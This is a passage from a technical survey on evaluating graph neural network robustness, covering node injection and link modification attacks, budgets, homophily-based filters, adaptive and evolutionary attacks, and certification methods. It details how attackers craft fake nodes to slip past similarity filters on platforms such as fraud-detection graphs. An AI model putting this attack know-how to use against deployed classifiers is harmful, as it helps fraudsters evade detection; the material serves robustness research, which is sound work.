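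The comparison between HGAttack and Blackknife doesn't show that an attacker loses nothing by seeing less of the graph, because the two attacks also differ in their surrogates and search methods. Blackknife's attacker also knows the true class of every target, which the attacker in the Graph Robustness Benchmark does not. This knowledge matters more than usual here because the surrogate is trained on the same nodes it is used to attack. Blackknife's attacker also sees many fragments of the graph at once, since a tenth of all papers are targets. Measuring the effect of a partial view would require running one attack twice with the same labels and budget, once on the fragments and once on the whole graph.

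## What changes to the graph should an attacker be allowed?

An evaluator has to decide which kinds of change to the graph an attacker can make, and how many, as well as what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows almost nothing about the victim will succeed if allowed to rewrite the whole graph, and even one who knows everything can do nothing if no changes are allowed.

### Modifying the graph or adding to it

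A graph modification attack adds or removes links among existing nodes, or edits their features. A graph injection attack adds new nodes and links them to existing ones without changing the existing nodes' features. Modification is the older approach and accounts for nine of the twelve attacks in the overview by Zheng and colleagues.

The Graph Robustness Benchmark describes modifying existing nodes as possible in theory but difficult in practice, because the attacker needs authority over the target nodes to change their contents. Creating an account or publishing a paper requires no such authority. Lan and Yuan add that widespread changes to existing nodes and links can easily set off a platform's alarms. The benchmark still includes a modification scenario because it shows how models behave under deliberate changes.

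The argument about authority is stronger in some settings than in others, because a link joins two nodes and the attacker may control only one. A new paper can cite any older paper without asking its authors, and because the benchmark treats links as running both ways, the citation also affects the model's prediction for the older paper. On a social platform, the target usually has to accept the fake account's friend request. Some modifications need no special access. For example, the criminal in Dai and colleagues' credit-scoring example only has to add contacts to his own account. Chen and colleagues suggest studying attackers who both add nodes and modify the existing graph, with a separate budget for each.

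### The constraints

Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 elsewhere, and let $X$ hold the features, one row per node. A modification attacker replaces them with $A'$ and $X'$ of the same size, subject to

$$\lVert A' - A \rVert_0 \le \Delta_A, \qquad \lVert X' - X \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The first expression counts the changed entries of $A$, and the second is the largest change to any single feature. A link between $u$ and $v$ occupies two entries of $A$, so budgets can differ by a factor of two depending on whether the evaluator counts entries or links.

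An injection attacker keeps $A$ and $X$ and extends them:

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & A_{\text{new}} \\ A_{\text{new}}^\top & O_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix}$$

$A_{\text{new}}$ records the links between old and new nodes, and $O_{\text{new}}$ those among the new nodes. If $V_{\text{new}}$ is the set of new nodes and $d_w$ the number of links of node $w$, the limits in Chen and colleagues' version are

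$$|V_{\text{new}}| \le \Delta, \qquad 1 \le d_w \le b, \qquad \min(X) \le X_{wi} \le \max(X) \quad \text{for every } w \in V_{\text{new}} \text{ and every feature } i$$

Zheng and colleagues use the same three limits, which they took from the KDD Cup 2020 competition. An example configuration in their software allows 20 new nodes, each with up to 20 links and features between −0.9 and 0.9.

The feature range stops an attacker from giving a fake paper a value of a million, which would dominate every average that included it. But the range applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can still combine permitted values in a way that no genuine paper does.

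In the running example, the target has feature 0.2, its neighbours have 0.6 and 0.4, and the model predicts A because the average is above zero. Suppose the attacker may only inject nodes with features between −0.9 and 0.9. One fake neighbour with feature −0.9 lowers the average to (1.2 − 0.9) / 4 = 0.075, and the prediction stays A. Two lower it to (1.2 − 1.8) / 5 = −0.12, and the prediction changes to B.

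A modification attacker who can only delete links cannot flip this target's prediction, because the target's own feature is positive. An attacker who can edit features could lower all three by 0.4, which would bring the average to zero and change the prediction to B, but would need control of all three nodes.

### Why injection can do at least as much harm

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on a linearised GNN, one without the function $\sigma$. Let $L_{\text{atk}}$ be the attacker's loss, which is lower when the model's predictions are worse. Their Theorem 1 concerns attackers who both play optimally against a fixed, undefended model. For any modification budget, there is an injection budget no larger than it for which

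$$L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_\theta(G'_{\text{inj}})\big) \le L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_\theta(G'_{\text{mod}})\big)$$

The proof turns each modification into an injection with the same effect on the target. Suppose the modification attacker links the target $u$ to an existing node $v$. The injection attacker instead creates a node $w$ and links it to both. The GCN's rule scales a neighbour's contribution by the link counts of both nodes, and each count includes the node itself. If $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the counts before the attack, then after one round the new neighbours contribute

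$$\frac{X_v}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}} \;\text{ (modification)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{X_w}{\sqrt{3\,(d_u+1)}} \;\text{ (injection)}$$

The 3 is the count for $w$, which has two links. The contributions are equal if

$$X_w = \sqrt{\frac{3}{d_v+1}}\; X_v$$

If $v$ has three links, $d_v$ is 4 and the fake node needs about 77% of $v$'s feature values. The theorem assumes that no node is isolated, so $d_v$ is at least 2 and the scaling factor is never above 1. The permitted range includes zero, so the scaled-down features fall inside it. With more rounds, information also travels from $v$ to $u$ through $w$, and Chen and colleagues show by induction that a suitable $X_w$ still exists.

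At this point, the two attacks do the same damage. But the injection attacker can do more damage by adjusting $X_w$, whereas the modification attacker cannot change $v$'s features. For deletions and feature changes, the proof attaches a fake node to the target alone. Chen and colleagues treat deletions only briefly because earlier work had found additions more harmful.

The theorem depends on counting one changed link as equal to one new node, although the new node comes with two links and a row of features that the attacker can choose. If the budget counted links, the injection attacker in the proof would use twice as much of it as the modification attacker. Whether it is easier to create a fake account than to link two existing accounts depends on the platform, so the theorem doesn't establish which attack is more dangerous for the same effort.

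### Why a simple filter removes the advantage

The freedom to choose $X_w$ also makes injected nodes conspicuous. Chen and colleagues measure how well a node fits its surroundings by comparing its features with those of its neighbours:

$$h_u = \text{sim}(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j}\sqrt{d_u}}\, X_j$$

Here $r_u$ is the weighted sum of the neighbours' features and $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite ones. This definition of homophily uses features because the usual definitions compare labels, and the attacker does not have all the labels.

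To push the target out of its class, the attacker moves $X_w$ away from the features typical of that class, which the target shares. Chen and colleagues prove that when the attacker uses PGD to adjust a fake node built as above, the node's similarity to the target never rises at any step. In their experiments, injection produced a separate group of nodes with far lower $h_u$ than any in the original graph, while modification shifted the distribution of $h_u$ only slightly.

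A defender can therefore delete links between dissimilar nodes before averaging. The defender finds the lowest similarity between any two linked nodes in the clean training graph and removes every link at or below that value. By Theorem 2, an injection does no more harm to the defended model than the modification it came from, provided the attacker builds the injection from added links as above and tunes the features with PGD on a linearised surrogate.

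To prove this, Chen and colleagues assume that a node's features are determined entirely by its class. A classifier that ignores links would be perfect on such data, so the theorem illustrates the mechanism but doesn't describe a realistic case. Their experiments with GNNGuard are better evidence, because injection did almost no damage to it while modification still changed some predictions.

In the running example, the defender from the previous section discards neighbours whose features differ from the node's own by more than 1. The fake nodes with feature −0.9 differ from the target by 1.1, so the defender drops both and the prediction returns to A.

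### Attacks that keep neighbours similar

The attacker can respond by making the fake nodes' features less extreme. Two fake nodes with feature −0.7 each differ from the target by only 0.9, so the defender keeps them. The average is then (1.2 − 1.4) / 5 = −0.04, and the prediction flips to B.

Chen and colleagues build this compromise into the attacker's objective by adding a term for homophily:

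$$\min_{G'} \; L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta}(G')\big) - \lambda\, \frac{1}{|V_{\text{new}}|} \sum_{w \in V_{\text{new}}} h_w$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much damage the attacker will sacrifice to make the fake nodes resemble their neighbours. The objective uses a weighted term rather than a strict limit because an attack that ignores homophily while it searches would break the limit with every link it added, and enforcing the limit would then remove all of those links. The term affects only the choice of $G'$, and the damage is still measured by the victim's accuracy.

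They tested injection attacks with and without this term on 38 defence models and six datasets: Cora, Citeseer, arXiv, the Amazon co-purchasing network Computers, the academic network Aminer and the Reddit post network. All the attacks used a three-layer GCN as the surrogate. The table gives accuracy on Cora, first under the ordinary attack and then with the homophily term added. PGD attaches the fake nodes at random and tunes only their features. TDGIA and ATDGIA choose the links by a rule of thumb, and AGIA chooses them using gradients.

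| Attack | Best defence that filters dissimilar neighbours | Best defence with extra training and normalisation | Average over all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 87.3% | 84.7% |
| PGD | 83.1% → 52.6% | 85.7% → 78.0% | 61.1% → 56.6% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% → 57.0% | 85.7% → 79.5% | 66.9% → 65.2% |
| AGIA | 83.4% → 47.2% | 85.8% → 75.3% | 60.1% → 53.8% |
| ATDGIA | 83.1% → 42.2% | 85.4% → 76.9% | 61.1% → 58.1% |

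Against the ordinary attacks, the best filter lost less than three points and seemed an excellent defence. Adding the homophily term showed that it had been overrated, as every attack in the table then pushed its accuracy below 61.8%, the accuracy of a classifier that ignores links. The strongest defences, which combine adversarial training with layer normalisation (rescaling each node's vector between rounds), still kept at least 75%. The drop was smaller on Citeseer, where adding the term to PGD lowered the best filter's accuracy only from 74.7% to about 69%.

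The homophily term makes attacks weaker against undefended models. Chen and colleagues found that the damage to a plain GCN shrank slightly as $\lambda$ grew, and they describe the term as trading one kind of strength for another. In the running example, if the first neighbour's feature is 0.9 instead of 0.6, the sum is 1.5. Two fakes at −0.9 then bring the average to −0.06 and still flip an undefended model's prediction, but two at −0.7 leave the average at 0.02 and the prediction at A.

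A black-box attacker does not know whether the victim model filters neighbours, so cannot tell which version of the attack to use. An evaluator can run both and report the lower accuracy for each model. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* proposes an attack meant to avoid the trade-off. It uses no surrogate model and bases the injected nodes on the target's existing neighbours so that they fit in without an explicit penalty.

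A fake account might have features close to the average of its 20 contacts and still look fake, because no real user would know that particular set of people. *JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a constraint on the whole graph, which rewards the attack for producing link patterns consistent with those of the original graph.

Checks on the number of links are even easier to pass. The Blackknife attack of Gao and colleagues swaps links one for one and leaves the distribution of link counts among its targets unchanged. Attacks that add and delete links independently shift this distribution, which can reveal them. But both kinds of attack change which nodes are neighbours, so a check on link counts does not limit the harm.

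### Global and local budgets

A global budget limits the number of changes in the whole graph, while a local budget limits the number at each node. For changes to links, they are

$$\sum_{u<v} |A'_{uv} - A_{uv}| \le \Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{v} |A'_{uv} - A_{uv}| \le \Delta_u \;\text{ for every node } u$$

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) combines both limits with a list of the links the attacker may change.

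Attacks on a single node have long had local budgets, but attacks on many nodes at once usually had only a global one. In their work on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues point out that a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 798 changes, while the average paper has 5.68 links and most have fewer than three. The 798 apparently counts each link in both directions, since 2,810 papers averaging 5.68 links have about 8,000 links in total, and 5% of those is about 400. Even 400 changes could replace every link of well over a hundred papers. Gosch and colleagues also found that most nodes whose predicted class an attack had flipped had received more changes than they originally had links.

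They therefore limited the changes at each node to half its number of links, rounded down, or a quarter on arXiv. Under the half limit, a paper with two or three links can gain or lose only one. A paper with one link can't be changed directly, although its neighbour's other links can.

Like PR-BCD, the LR-BCD attack uses gradients to weight candidate changes, taking a random block of them at a time to save memory. It then goes through the candidates from the highest weight down and accepts each one only if it fits within the global budget and the local budgets of the nodes at both ends.

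The table shows how the local limit affects the measured accuracy of a normally trained GCN on inductive splits. The global budget is 25% of the test nodes' links, which on Cora-ML is only about 0.7 changes per test node.

| Dataset | No attack | Global limit only (PR-BCD) | Global and local limits (LR-BCD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 38.0% | 48.5% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 38.0% | 45.3% |
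| Cora | 79.9% | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| Pubmed | 77.4% | 39.3% | 52.8% |

On Cora-ML, the local limit raised the GCN's robust accuracy by 10.5 points with the same model and global budget. At a global budget of 10%, the difference was only 1.8 points, because an attacker who can make fewer changes has less opportunity to concentrate them on the same nodes.

Part of the gap may come from the search algorithms. In principle, the more restricted attacker can never do better, but on one synthetic dataset LR-BCD reduced accuracy to 45.1% and PR-BCD only to 47.1%, a difference smaller than the standard errors. *EvA* also found stronger attacks than LR-BCD under the same two limits. Even when the half-degree rule was not enforced, its evolutionary search broke the rule less often than PR-BCD because it spread its changes more widely.

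Local limits also affect the results of adversarial training. On Citeseer at a 25% budget, GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD kept 70.1% accuracy under LR-BCD and 60.9% under PR-BCD. Trained against PR-BCD, it kept 68.5% and 64.3%. Training without local limits also led the model to emphasise differences between neighbours, which most GNNs smooth out. Its weights were much like those that GPRGNN learns when links carry no information.

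A fixed local budget makes nodes with few links easier to flip. In the running example, two fakes at −0.9 flip a target with two neighbours. If the target had ten neighbours and the same average of 0.4, its features and theirs would add up to 4.4, and the attacker would need five fakes. Ngo and colleagues argue that the usual way of choosing targets, by the model's confidence and at random, leaves out many well-connected nodes and so makes attacks look stronger. Their targets therefore include the ten correctly classified nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest.

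The injection rules above cap the number of links each fake node can have but set no local limit for existing nodes, so any number of fake nodes may attach to the same target. An attacker with 20 fake nodes could link all of them to a paper that has two genuine citations.

### When the right answer changes too

A budget is supposed to stop an attack from changing a node's true class. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, tested whether the common budgets do this. The true class can't be checked on real data, so they generated graphs from a known random process, a contextual stochastic block model. The process assigns each node to one of two classes at random, then links each pair of nodes with a probability fitted to Cora, 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't. It draws each node's features around a centre for its class, and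 a parameter $K$ sets the distance between the two centres relative to the spread of the features.

Because the process that generates the graphs is known, one can calculate a node's most probable class from its features and links. A link to a class A node is 0.63 / 0.15 = 4.2 times as likely if the node is in class A as if it is in class B, so each such link multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 4.2. A typical node's features multiply the odds of its class by about $e^{K^2/2}$, which is 1.6 for $K = 1$ and 90 for $K = 3$. One misleading link therefore outweighs the features when $K = 1$, but it takes three or four when $K = 3$. Nodes in these graphs have about four links on average.

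In this inductive experiment, a new node joined a graph of 1,000 nodes, and the attacker linked it to nodes of the other class. The table shows how often this changed the new node's most probable class.

| Links added to the new node | $K = 1$ | $K = 3$ | $K = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| As many as it had | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
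| As many as it had, plus two | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

When $K = 1$, the best possible classifier correctly classifies 68.4% of new nodes from features alone and 91.7% when it also uses links. When $K = 5$, features alone give 99.3%, so links and changes to them hardly matter. Cora is closer to the $K = 1$ case, since the link-free classifier in Chen and colleagues' tests was about 24 points less accurate than the best GNNs.

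The last row is the budget at which Zügner and colleagues' attack left only 1% of targets correctly classified. At that budget, a perfect classifier would also change its prediction for nearly every target on these artificial graphs with $K = 1$. Keeping the old prediction for those targets would be an error, but the usual measure of robust accuracy counts it as a success.

Gosch and colleagues call this *over-robustness*. To measure it, they compared the number of changes a model withstood with the number that the best possible classifier would withstand. When an attack linked the target to the most similar nodes from other classes, 30.3% of the measured robustness of a GCN with $K = 0.5$ was over-robustness. Under Zügner and colleagues' attack, which targets the model's own weaknesses, the share was 11.4%. Adding label propagation, which spreads known labels along links and combines them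 with the GNN's predictions, reduced the share from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy.

They could not measure over-robustness on real graphs, but they found signs of it. On an inductive split of Cora-ML, the typical GCN prediction for a paper with a single link stayed the same after more than ten changes, even though every added link went to papers of the same wrong class.

A model should match the best classifier that sees the same graph, and beyond a certain number of false links, even that classifier will change its prediction. The attack arguably does not change the node's class, because the process draws the class before the links, and a fraudster does not become honest when honest accounts befriend him. A defender who knew which links were false would want to keep the old prediction. But a model that sees only the altered graph cannot tell this fraudster from an honest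 user with the same features and contacts. If it keeps labelling him a fraudster, it will mislabel the honest user too.

The half-degree limit in Gosch and colleagues' adversarial training paper is partly a response to this finding, but it does not remove the problem. In the artificial graphs, half the average number of links is two, and two links changed the most probable class of a quarter of the nodes when $K = 1$. Comparisons between models are less affected. Gosch and colleagues found the same ranking of models with or without correcting for changed classes when the attack was strong, but the correction could reorder the models considerably when the attack was weak.

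## Does withstanding black-box attacks show that a model is robust?

The budget fixes a set of graphs that an attacker may produce. An evaluator would like to know the victim's accuracy on the worst of them:

$$\text{acc}^*(f_\theta) = \min_{G' : d(G, G') \le \Delta} \text{acc}(f_\theta, G')$$

An attack finds one graph in this set, so the model's accuracy on that graph is only an upper bound on $\text{acc}^*$. When an attack fails, a damaging change may still exist that this attacker did not find.

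A transfer attack usually gives a looser bound than an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs against the particular victim and its defence. In the running example, suppose the victim discards neighbours whose features differ from the target's feature of 0.2 by more than 1. The attacker can link the target to existing nodes, some with feature −2.0 and others with −0.7. A transfer attack that uses an undefended surrogate picks the nodes at −2.0 first. The victim discards them, however many there are, and still predicts A. An attacker who knows about the filter links the target to two nodes at −0.7 and flips the prediction to B. An evaluator who ran only the transfer attack would wrongly record this target as robust at any budget.

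### Kerckhoffs's principle and the benchmark's reply

Keeping the defence secret would make it harder for attackers to adapt to it. But Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Zheng and colleagues likewise write that nobody can expect to keep a defence completely secret, and that a general defence should keep part of its robustness when attackers know something about it.

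Their benchmark nevertheless hides the defence from the attacker. They argue that it compensates by testing each attack against many defences and each defence against many attacks, so a method has to work in general.

This reply addresses specialisation but not secrecy, because the benchmark's gradient-based attacks all compute their changes on a surrogate, without knowing the victim's defence. A defence that blocks the kind of change such attacks tend to produce will block most of them, and adding more of them will not reveal its weakness.

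In the benchmark's ranking for Aminer, an academic network with about 660,000 nodes, the top model was an adversarially trained GAT. Its accuracy was 67.9% without an attack and between 67.7% and 68.0% under five injection attacks. Injecting random nodes did as much damage as the most effective attack. We can't tell from these figures whether the model really withstands injection or whether the five attacks failed to exploit its weak point.

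The score used for ranking is also higher than the lowest accuracy measured, because it is a weighted average of the accuracies under each attack and on the unattacked graph, with about two thirds of the weight on the lowest. For an undefended GAT on the test nodes with the fewest links, the lowest accuracy was 42.4% and the score was 47.5%.

### Attacks designed for each defence

Researchers studying image classifiers had already learned not to rely on transfer attacks. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner circumvented ten methods for detecting manipulated images, and a year later Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defences they studied. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) tested graph defences in the same way. Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published defences by approach and chose seven, usually the most cited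 of each kind.

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes links between nodes that have few features in common |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the matrix of links with an approximation that keeps only its main patterns |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph along with the model's parameters |
| GRAND | Trains on many copies of the data with some features blanked out, and rewards consistent predictions |
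| GNNGuard | Filters out links between dissimilar nodes in every round |
| RGCN | Represents nodes by probability distributions and gives less weight to uncertain features |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median |

They ran evasion and poisoning attacks on Cora-ML and Citeseer, against the whole test set and against single nodes. For fairness, they tuned each defence and an undefended GCN to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy. For comparison, they also tested each defence on graphs altered to attack an ordinary GCN, as most earlier papers had done.

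Adapting an attack mostly meant finding out which changes a defence would let through. SVD-GCN, for example, filters out most of the links that a standard attack adds, and its gradients are too unstable to follow. Write $\delta A$ for the attacker's changes to the matrix of links $A$, and LRA for the approximation that SVD-GCN applies. While searching, Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced

$$\text{LRA}(A + \delta A) \quad \text{with} \quad \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W$$

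where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $W$ measures how well each possible link fits the main patterns of the clean graph. The attack then favours links that the approximation will keep, which were mostly links to nodes that already had many. They restored the full defence before measuring its accuracy. On Cora-ML, a budget of 2% of the links was enough to bring SVD-GCN below 24%. Its own developers had tried an adaptive attack of a different design and found much less damage, so a failed adaptive attack is not proof of robustness either.

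Mujkanovic and colleagues measured the area under each curve of accuracy against attack budget. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the part above the accuracy of a classifier that ignores links. Adaptive attacks reduced this area by 40% on average compared with transferred attacks, which is not the same as a 40-point drop in accuracy. Under attacks on the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN. GRAND and the soft-median defence kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their developers had reported.

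The defences also failed in different ways. Adding links to well-connected nodes worked best against SVD-GCN, while deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. A filter like GNNGuard's can remove false links but can't restore genuine ones that an attacker has deleted. This weakens Zheng and colleagues' reply, because a fixed collection of attacks is unlikely to include the right one for each new defence.

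Mujkanovic and colleagues found a use for transferred attacks. They tested each model on the altered graphs designed for the others. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model damaged it most, but attacks designed for other defences, especially ProGNN, were often strong too. They therefore published the altered graphs as a black-box test for new defences. If any of these graphs removes a defence's advantage, the defence is not robust, and nobody needs to design a new attack to show it. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of robustness. For example, they report that SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs designed for it.

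### Why a low success rate can mislead

The benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in 2026 leaves out attacks tailored to a defence's mechanism, because they wanted to study a practical setting in which neither side knows the other's method. Their results show how poorly aimed untailored attacks can be. They compared evasion attacks on defended models in 45 combinations of dataset, model and budget. In 19 of them, their crude baseline did the most damage, beating six published attacks that had taken far more computation. In such cases, a low success rate may reflect the weakness of the attacks more than the strength of the defence.

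GNNGuard did best in this benchmark, with an average misclassification rate of about 5% on three citation networks when the attacker could change one link. The benchmark's marginal difference between PR-BCD computed on a surrogate and on the defended model seems to conflict with the 2023 results of Mujkanovic and colleagues, but the two studies did not adapt their attacks equally well. A defence that removes links below a similarity threshold also removes the gradient for those links, so an attacker who only follows the defended model's gradient learns little about them. Mujkanovic and colleagues switched such thresholds off while searching for an attack and back on for the final test. They also let the attacker change more links, up to twice the number the target has.

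On Chameleon, a dataset whose linked nodes tend to differ in class, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was zero under every attack. GNNGuard had deleted every link in the graph, so an attacker who could change only links could not affect its predictions.

### An evolutionary attack that uses only outputs

In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh and colleagues take a different approach to adaptive attacks. Their search never looks inside the victim model, so they don't have to work out how to get a useful gradient from each defence. With the settings they use in most experiments, it works as follows:

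1. Create 1,024 random candidates, each a list of links to add or delete that stays within the budget.
2. Apply each candidate to the graph, run the victim on the result and record its accuracy on the target nodes.
3. Keep the best candidates. To produce new ones, draw two candidates at random, take the better as a parent, and splice pairs of parents' lists together.
4. Replace about 1% of the entries with random links, each touching a target node that the victim still classifies correctly.
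5. Repeat for 500 rounds.

The search improves on gradients by testing whole changes in combination. A gradient describes the effect of slightly raising one link's weight. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found many cases where adding the whole link had the opposite effect to the one the gradient indicated, or where two links that each lowered the model's loss raised it when added together.

The choice of score mattered most. At a 10% budget on Cora-ML, a basic version of the search left a GCN with 76.9% accuracy. Limiting the random replacements as in step 4 lowered this to 68.8%, scoring candidates by accuracy alone lowered it to 48.3%, and doing both lowered it to 42.0%. Cross-entropy, the usual alternative, keeps increasing as an already misclassified node moves further from its true class, so the search uses up budget on changes that don't reduce accuracy.

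On average, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tested it on a GPRGNN adversarially trained against LR-BCD, using an inductive split of Cora-ML and a 10% budget. The model kept 66.9% accuracy under PRBCD but only 56.6% under EvA, so testing only with PRBCD would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten points. Adversarial training still helped, since a normally trained GPRGNN kept only 42.2%.

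EvA is not always stronger than PRBCD. With a 1% budget on the much larger arXiv graph, PRBCD did slightly more damage until Akhondzadeh and colleagues divided the targets into groups and attacked one group at a time. PRBCD also did better on single targets with one change, but EvA did better with two or more.

EvA has a "black-box" method, but few outsiders could use it. The search evaluates about 500 × 1,024 = 512,000 altered graphs, which would take six days at one query per second, and the attacker would have to add and delete hundreds of links for each query. The attacker would also need the true classes of the target nodes to compute the accuracy, and an attacker in the Graph Robustness Benchmark doesn't have them. *EvA* acknowledges that running the model so many times can be unrealistic and leaves a version with fewer queries to future work. An evaluator who owns the model has none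 of these problems, so the attack is better suited to measuring worst-case robustness than to simulating an outside attacker.

### Certificates as a lower bound

Better attacks keep lowering the upper bound, but they can't show how close it is to the true minimum. A robustness certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change within a stated budget alters a given prediction.

The running example is small enough to do this by hand. If the attacker may change one link, the worst addition is a neighbour with feature −0.8, the lowest that passes the defender's filter, which gives an average of (1.2 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.1. The worst deletion removes the neighbour with the higher feature and leaves an average of (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3. Both averages are positive, so the prediction A withstands any single change.

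Certified accuracy counts only the correct predictions that have such a guarantee, so for the same model and budget,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{acc}^* \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any attack}$$

In practice the two bounds seldom concern the same budget. A certificate for links typically covers a few changes in the whole graph, up to about 20, whereas a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows about 400. Comparing the bounds makes more sense for attacks on single nodes, which also use small budgets.

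### How randomised smoothing certifies links

Checking every permitted graph is impossible for a real GNN. Randomised smoothing, the voting method behind Gosch and colleagues' certificates, avoids this. To make each noisy copy of the graph, the defender adds each missing link with probability $p_+$ and deletes each existing link with probability $p_-$. With $\phi(G)$ for a noisy copy of $G$ and $f$ for the original classifier, the classifier $g$ that takes the vote is

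$$g_v(G) = \arg\max_y \; \Pr\big[f_v(\phi(G)) = y\big]$$

The guarantee comes from the noise. If $p_+ = 0.01$ and $p_- = 0.6$, and the attacker adds one link, the noise creates that link in 1% of copies of the clean graph and deletes it from 60% of copies of the attacked graph.

| In the noisy copy, the link is | Copies of the clean graph | Copies of the attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 99% | 60% |
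| Present | 1% | 40% |

The clean and attacked graphs can produce the same copies, but with different probabilities. Suppose the model classifies 90% of the clean graph's copies as class A. The defender doesn't know which copies these are, so the certificate assumes the worst case, in which they all lack the added link, because copies without it become rarer under attack. Since 99% of the clean graph's copies lack the link, 90/99 ≈ 91% of those are classified as A. In the attacked graph, 60% of the copies lack the link, so A still gets at least 0.91 × 60% ≈ 55% of the votes. A therefore keeps its majority wherever in the graph the attacker adds the link.

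The lowest vote share that gives this guarantee is 82.5%. For two added links the required share is 98.6%, and for three it is 99.0%. The defender also has to estimate the share from a limited number of copies and allow for sampling error. Even if 1,000 copies all vote for A, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that the true share is above 99.3%.

More noise makes guarantees easier to obtain. With $p_+ = 0.1$, a 75% share is enough to withstand one added link. But a paper in Cora-ML has about 2,800 possible neighbours, so this setting would add about 280 false links on average, while $p_- = 0.6$ would leave about two of the paper's roughly six genuine links. Even $p_+ = 0.01$ would add 28 false links. GNNs classify such noisy graphs poorly. According to *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), clean accuracy falls below 50% at $p_+ = 0.1$.

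The certificate is also pessimistic, because it assumes the worst classifier that could have produced the observed votes. A real GNN may withstand many changes that the method can't certify. So neither low certified accuracy nor a failed attack shows whether a model is robust.

### Certificates for new nodes

Most earlier certificates for node classification used the transductive setting, where a defender can memorise the clean graph. Lai and colleagues use an inductive split and assume an attacker who knows the graph, its features and the classifier. They aim to keep the heavy noise that makes guarantees possible while limiting how much it reduces accuracy.

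Lai and colleagues' method repairs each noisy copy before passing it to the GNN, adding and removing links according to how similar the nodes' features are. This step needs no new proof because smoothing works for any classifier, including the repair and the GNN combined. The repair rules use only features, so they also apply to nodes absent from training. After the GNN makes its predictions, a filter discards low-confidence votes. Discarding votes does change the calculation, so Lai and colleagues prove a new certificate for it.

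On Citeseer, with up to 20 added links, ordinary smoothing had a clean accuracy of 14.7%. Repairing the copies raised this to 70.9%. Together, repair and the confidence filter raised certified accuracy from 14.7% to 72.6%. The improvement is large partly because the baseline was below the 17% or so that random guessing would get on Citeseer's six classes. On Cora-ML, Lai and colleagues report that certified accuracy against 20 added links improved by 409%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how low the baseline was.

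A model can withstand 20 false links on a paper with two or three genuine ones only if it relies mainly on features, or on links that the features confirm. As with adversarial training, the baseline to beat is therefore the clean accuracy of a classifier that ignores links. The guarantee also covers only links among existing nodes, not the injected nodes in the benchmark's other scenario.

GNNCert takes another approach that needs no random noise. It assigns every link to one of several groups by a fixed rule, and the GNN's prediction on the graph formed by each group counts as one vote. A changed link belongs to only one group, so it can alter at most one vote. If the votes from 50 groups split 40 to 10, the attacker has to change 15 votes to force a tie, so the prediction is safe against any 14 changes. The drawback is that each graph contains only a fiftieth of the links. Adding the feature-based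 repair raised GNNCert's certified accuracy on Cora-ML by 13.9%.

An attacker can also target the certificate itself. The defender sees the altered graph, not the clean one, so to rule out that three added links changed a prediction, the certificate must cover the deletion of three links. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used their evolutionary search to reduce the number of nodes with such a certificate on Cora-ML. At a 5% budget, certified accuracy fell below the accuracy of a classifier that ignores links, while the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same. The attack didn't make any guarantee false, but a defender who checked only accuracy on some labelled nodes would not have noticed the loss of certificates.

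### Where conformal guarantees stop

Conformal prediction has a similar limitation in the inductive setting. On Cora-ML, the robust prediction sets of Zargarbashi and Bojchevski keep their guarantee when an attacker adds at most one feature entry and deletes at most three. The proof assumes that the calibration nodes are clean.

In the transductive setting, the defender can ensure this by computing the calibration scores on the clean graph before the attack. When new nodes arrive, however, the defender has to recompute the scores to keep even the ordinary guarantee. If an attacker controls some of the new links, the recomputed scores are no longer clean, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski leave this setting to future work.

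The problem also appears in experiments with the evolutionary attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues altered links to widen the gap between the scores of the test nodes and the calibration nodes. As the attack budget grew, the share of prediction sets that contained the true class fell quickly, though more slowly for an adversarially trained GCN. They attacked ordinary conformal prediction, not the robust version.

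### Realism, comparability and the worst case

One argument for black-box testing is that it is more realistic. Mujkanovic and colleagues concede that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data, so transfer attacks also matter for security. A test that assumes full knowledge may lead a developer to reject a model that no real attacker could break.

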